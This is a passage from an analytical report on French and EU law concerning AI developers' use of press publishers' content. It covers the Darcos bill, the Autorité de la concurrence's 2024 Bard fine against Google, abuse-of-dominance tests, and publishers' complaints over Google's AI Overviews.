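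The alternative is a compulsory scheme, in which developers may use content without permission but must pay for it. France Digitale, the start-up association, had suggested this for content freely accessible on the web. Farchy and Blain feared that uniform payments would undervalue the best content and that negotiations would be slow. They did not rule the idea out, because voluntary licensing was also developing slowly.

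A month later, a report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, called the lack of a data market worrying and set out eight principles for paying rights holders. The European Commission has told French deputies that it is assessing whether new measures are needed to make licensing easier.

French legislators have since concentrated on strengthening rights holders' position in court. Farchy and Blain found that AI companies in France usually refused to negotiate, sometimes by denying that they had used the works. A bill by Senator Laure Darcos would have civil courts presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication made this likely, unless the provider proved otherwise. The culture committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, adopted this version of the bill in June 2026.

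The Sénat passed the Darcos bill unanimously in April 2026, but the lower house has twice failed to reach it, first on 11 June (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). In November the committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026), but deputies ran out of time the next day, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

Mistral and the digital industry association Afnum oppose the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Its effect on competition would depend largely on whether small developers could get affordable licences. A company that already has contracts with most of the French press would have less to fear from the bill's presumption than a newcomer with none. If publishers charged the newcomer as much as they charge OpenAI, the bill could widen the gap between the two companies.

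## Can using publishers' content without consent be an abuse of dominance?

Using publishers' content without consent could be an abuse if a dominant company imposes unfair terms on them, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's 2024 opinion. The Autorité raised this only as a possibility and accused nobody of it. Three months earlier, it had fined Google partly over the use of press articles in an AI chatbot, but for breaking promises rather than for abusing a dominant position. The argument for abuse is strongest against Google, because for a time publishers could keep their articles out of its chatbot only by also withdrawing them from its search engine.

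### Google's promises and Bard

In July 2019 France gave press publishers and news agencies "related rights", which are separate from authors' copyright and let them authorise or refuse the online reuse of their publications. Google announced that it would stop showing protected content unless publishers gave permission, and most gave it without payment. After publishers complained, the Autorité ordered Google in April 2020 to negotiate, and in July 2021 it fined the company €500 million for disobeying. The dispute seemed to end in June 2022, when Google committed to negotiate payment in good faith on transparent criteria and to keep those talks from affecting its other business with the press.

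Google launched its chatbot Bard in France on 13 July 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 24-D-03 du 15 mars 2024* (2024) sets out how Bard used press content. Google acknowledged that some of the data behind PaLM 2, the model that powered Bard, came from press sites, but did not say whether any were French. (The Autorité's later opinion wrongly names the model as Gemini.) When someone asked about the news, Bard also searched Google for current information. Google had told publishers about neither use. It was already collecting data for PaLM 2 while negotiating the commitments with the Autorité, but did not mention this during the negotiations.

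That silence broke Commitment 1, which required transparency. Google also broke Commitment 6, on keeping the payment talks separate from other business, because until 28 September 2023 publishers could keep their content out of Bard only by blocking Google's crawler. Blocking it would also have removed their pages from Google Search, Discover and News, the services for which they were negotiating payment, and so reduced what they could claim.

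Google then introduced Google-Extended, an instruction that site owners can add to their robots.txt file to stop Google from using their content for Bard without leaving Search. It applies only to future use, because Google says it cannot remove content from a model it has already trained. On 10 October 2023, the Autorité's investigators found that Bard still gave a detailed summary of the day's news from the broadcaster TF1, whose sites had adopted the instruction. Six days earlier, the independent trustee monitoring Google had judged the company's compliance with Commitment 6 satisfactory, but the Autorité disagreed.

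The €250 million fine covered much more than Bard. Google had also given publishers incomplete information, made offers they could not check, excluded headlines from its calculations and failed to cooperate fully with the trustee. These failures broke Commitments 1, 2 and 4 and the duty to cooperate. The Autorité set a single amount for all the breaches, so the share that relates to Bard is unknown. Google settled without contesting the breaches or admitting guilt, so the Autorité did not have to defend its reasoning against Google's objections.

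The Autorité also left open whether related rights cover an AI service's use of press publications. It did not need to decide this because Google had committed to transparency either way. The decision is therefore a weak precedent against companies such as OpenAI and Mistral AI, which were not parties to these commitments.

### What an abuse case would have to prove

In the June 2024 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence reported that several publishers said AI developers had never informed them, asked their permission or paid them. It considered the enforcement of intellectual property rights outside the opinion's scope, but added that competition law could "in principle" address the problem as a breach of fair trading, and therefore as an exploitative abuse.

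The Autorité did not develop the idea further. It cited its 2023 decision on PlayStation 4 accessories as evidence that it punishes anticompetitive conduct disguised as the protection of intellectual property. That precedent concerns owners who enforce their rights too aggressively, so it fits an overreaching publisher better than a developer that uses a publisher's work without consent.

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026), an interim ruling against Meta over press content on its social networks, explains the legal test more fully. The Autorité would first have to define a market and show that the company using the content dominates it. For Google, that market could be general search, where the Autorité has already described the company's dominance as "extraordinary" in some respects. Dominance would be harder to show for OpenAI, because ChatGPT's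 share of AI assistant users, just under half in May 2026, is below the level that the European Commission treats as strong evidence of dominance.

The Autorité would then have to show that the company imposed its terms, that they were unfair, and that they left publishers or others worse off. Terms are unfair if they go beyond what the company needs for a legitimate aim, and a dominant company normally has to prove that its terms do not. A price can be unfair if it bears no reasonable relation to the value of what the company receives. Terms that are ambiguous or hard to understand can be unfair too.

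The Autorité would not have to prove that dominance caused the unfair terms. This matters for AI because developers without market power have also used articles without paying. If the law required proof of causation, Google could argue that it only did what other developers did.

The requirement that the company "imposed" its terms is harder to meet. A developer that copies a newspaper's site without contacting its owner has not obviously imposed any terms, even if it has infringed copyright. Google's conduct with Bard fits the test better, because Google made publishers choose between supplying both the chatbot and the search engine and supplying neither.

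The Autorité can also argue that a dominant company abuses its position when it defeats the purpose of a law without formally breaking it. It made this argument against Meta, which had given publishers too little information to negotiate the payments that French law requires. To apply the argument to AI, the Autorité would probably have to show that the law on related rights was meant to cover AI.

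### Is an opt-out a real choice?

Some developers reportedly rely on the French exception for text and data mining, which applies regardless of purpose unless the author has objected. A developer that finds no opt-out on a newspaper's site can argue that it did not need permission to train its model on the site's content.

A publisher's failure to object is a good defence if objecting would do the publisher little harm. Suppose a regional newspaper gets a million visits a month, 600,000 of them through Google Search, and AI answers would take away a tenth of those 600,000. The newspaper would lose 60,000 visits a month by supplying the AI, but 600,000 by refusing if it can refuse only by leaving Search. It will stay in Search and supply the AI even if it thinks the terms are terrible, so its failure to object is very weak evidence that the terms are fair.

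The real dependence may be greater than in this example. Meta told the Autorité that Google's share of traffic to press publishers' sites rose from 56% to 70% between January 2023 and June 2025. Meta wanted to show that publishers depended on Google's services rather than Meta's, so its figures should be treated with some caution.

A newspaper that refuses consent for its content to be used may achieve little, since a chatbot can often find the same news elsewhere. The newspaper loses its visitors from Google, and readers still get the news from the chatbot.

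The exception is also a weaker defence for what a chatbot shows its users than for training. It allows developers to copy articles for analysis, but does not by itself allow them to publish passages. The law on related rights permits links and very short extracts, unless the extracts replace the article or make it unnecessary to read it. An AI summary may well do that. However, a developer can reply that a summary in new words contains no extract, and that nobody owns the facts it reports, such as a court blocking a closure. Google told the Autorité that Bard had a filter to remove draft answers containing recognisable text from press sites.

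### Paying too little and paying too much

The Autorité warned that AI companies might exploit publishers by using their work unfairly, but also that large payments to publishers could be an abuse. The two warnings are consistent because they concern harm to different groups. A dominant company harms publishers if it pays far less than their articles are worth, and harms smaller developers if it pays so much, or on such exclusive terms, that those developers cannot get the same articles. It could do both by buying exclusive rights from a leading national newspaper while taking regional newspapers' articles for nothing. Paying a reasonable price and leaving publishers free to sell to others could avoid both harms.

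Using content without paying can also put competitors at a disadvantage. Suppose a newspaper needs to stay in Google Search and so supplies Google's AI for free, but blocks a start-up's crawler and asks €200,000 a year for a licence. Google then gets the content more cheaply than the start-up only because it owns the search engine. Making Google pay would reduce this advantage.

The risk to small developers depends on whether they would have to pay publishers too. A competition order against Google would bind only Google, but a court ruling that every chatbot needs a licence to use news would also bind start-ups, and publishers might treat whatever Google pays as the normal price. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could lead Europe towards a "licensing economy", in which multinationals supply AI as a service and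 creators still lack a fair share of the revenue.

The French law on related rights offers some protection, because it bases payment on the direct and indirect revenue a service earns from press publications. A small developer would therefore owe less than Google for the same articles. But the law allows a flat fee when the parties cannot calculate a share of revenue, and a flat fee is a greater burden for small companies.

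The administrative work could also be a burden. In July 2026 the Autorité ordered Meta to give publishers two years of monthly figures on how people used their content on each of its services, along with revenue figures and the rules for displaying articles. Meta, which had revenue of nearly $201 billion in 2025, can afford this, but a start-up with 20 employees would struggle to do the same. A remedy designed for a dominant company could therefore be a bad model for a law that applies to everyone.

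### The dispute over Google's AI summaries

On 22 July 2026 Google launched AI Overviews, which are AI-generated summaries above the usual search results, in France. Euronews' *Google AI summaries French daily newspapers file complaint with competition authority* (2026) reports that publishers fear people who already have an answer will not click through to their sites, which would reduce their advertising income. Three French trade associations for online publishers and digital marketing raised similar concerns about AI Overviews and AI Mode, another AI feature in Google Search, in GESTE's *Google AI Overviews AI Mode* (2026).

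On 11 August the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (Apig), whose members publish more than 300 newspapers, complained to the Autorité about Google. PPC Land's *Google faces French complaint as AI summaries cut traffic* (2026) reports that Apig asked the authority to enforce the 2022 commitments. MLex's *Google's AI Overviews draws antitrust complaint in France* (2026) quotes an Apig statement objecting that Google had used press content in new formats "with no upfront approval nor dedicated remuneration".

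Relying on the commitments is a sensible strategy because Apig only has to prove that Google broke them, without proving again that Google is dominant or showing that its terms are unfair. The Bard decision helps Apig because it shows that a new AI service can breach the duties of transparency and neutrality. In the same settlement, Google had also offered to include in its payment calculations services other than Search, Discover and News that might display protected content. AI Overviews appear within Search, so Google would find it difficult to argue that they fall entirely outside the commitments.

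Apig's demand for payment is harder to win because it depends on whether the summaries contain protected content. Google can also point to the licences it has signed with publishers, although paying one newspaper does not make the terms fair for another. Much will depend on whether publishers can refuse AI Overviews and still appear in normal search results, which would make Google's position much stronger than it was with Bard.

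In October, French publishers also took their case to the European Commission. The Commission had already opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI on unfair terms, and whether this puts rival developers at a disadvantage. It is therefore examining both exploitation and exclusion. Opening an investigation does not mean that the Commission has found an infringement, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it.

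### Do related rights cover chatbots?

The EU's Court of Justice may soon answer the question the Autorité left open in 2024. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, claims that Google's chatbot reproduced parts of its articles without permission or payment, Courthouse News reported from the hearing. A Hungarian court asked the EU court how copyright law applies.

On 3 November 2026 the EU court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, concluded that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves and reuses their articles in real time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. He limited this to "certain circumstances", and his advice does not bind the judges. They should rule in about six months, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026).

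The opinion matters most for grounding. If the judges agree with it, Apig will have a better argument that Google owes payment for AI summaries. Even then, infringing a publisher's rights would not automatically be an abuse of dominance, since a small developer could infringe them too. An abuse case would still require proof of dominance and unfair terms.

Senator Laure Darcos's bill on presumed AI use, which stalled in the Assemblée nationale in November, would help publishers who suspect that a model was trained on their work but cannot prove it. The bill would make less difference in a competition case, because the Autorité can question companies itself. When it questioned Google, the company admitted that PaLM 2's training data included press content.

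A bill from the deputy Erwan Balanant on payment under related rights would let Arcom, the media regulator, order platforms to hand over the information needed to calculate payments. Arcom could also set the amount if negotiations fail. The Assemblée nationale passed the bill in March 2026 and the Sénat amended it in June, leaving a joint committee to work on the differences. In May, the EU court confirmed that member states may set rules for determining fair payment to publishers, and APIG (2026) welcomed the ruling as support for the bill.

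### What the Autorité can order in the meantime

A full abuse case can take years, and a newspaper that loses its readers may not survive that long. The Autorité can therefore order interim measures before it decides whether a company has broken the law. In the 2024 opinion, it argued that such measures could be especially useful in AI, where a dominant company might get too far ahead while new markets were still forming. The European Commission has a similar power but must meet a stricter standard of evidence, and has used it less.

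To order interim measures, the Autorité needs evidence that the conduct may be unlawful and that it is causing serious and immediate harm. Harm to one company or one sector is enough. The conduct does not have to be the only cause of the harm, so Google could not defeat a request merely by showing that newspapers were already in financial difficulty.

For example, Meta stopped paying Apig's members for related rights after 31 January 2025, when their earlier agreement expired. Its first offer for a new agreement was 70% to 80% lower in total, which Meta justified by the closure of its Facebook News service. The Autorité ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith, provide the missing information within 15 days and avoid making publishers' content less visible during the talks. It has not yet decided whether Meta committed an abuse.

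Apig wants a similar order against Google, according to Landauro's *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI*. Part of the Autorité's reasoning about Meta would apply well to Google. Meta had argued that it could not be harming publishers much because it sent them so few readers. The Autorité replied that this made the harm worse, since a platform that keeps readers for itself also keeps the advertising revenue. A search page that answers readers' questions before they open the newspaper could likewise keep both.

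But the Autorité refused two of Apig's requests in the Meta case. It would not make Meta keep paying the old amount, because it cannot set prices for the parties, even temporarily, and it would not set a deadline for an agreement. It could more easily order Google to offer a separate opt-out for AI summaries, because that would require no decision about price. The process may also be slower than publishers hope. The Autorité wrote in 2024 that interim decisions often took less than six months, but Apig waited almost ten months for the order against Meta.
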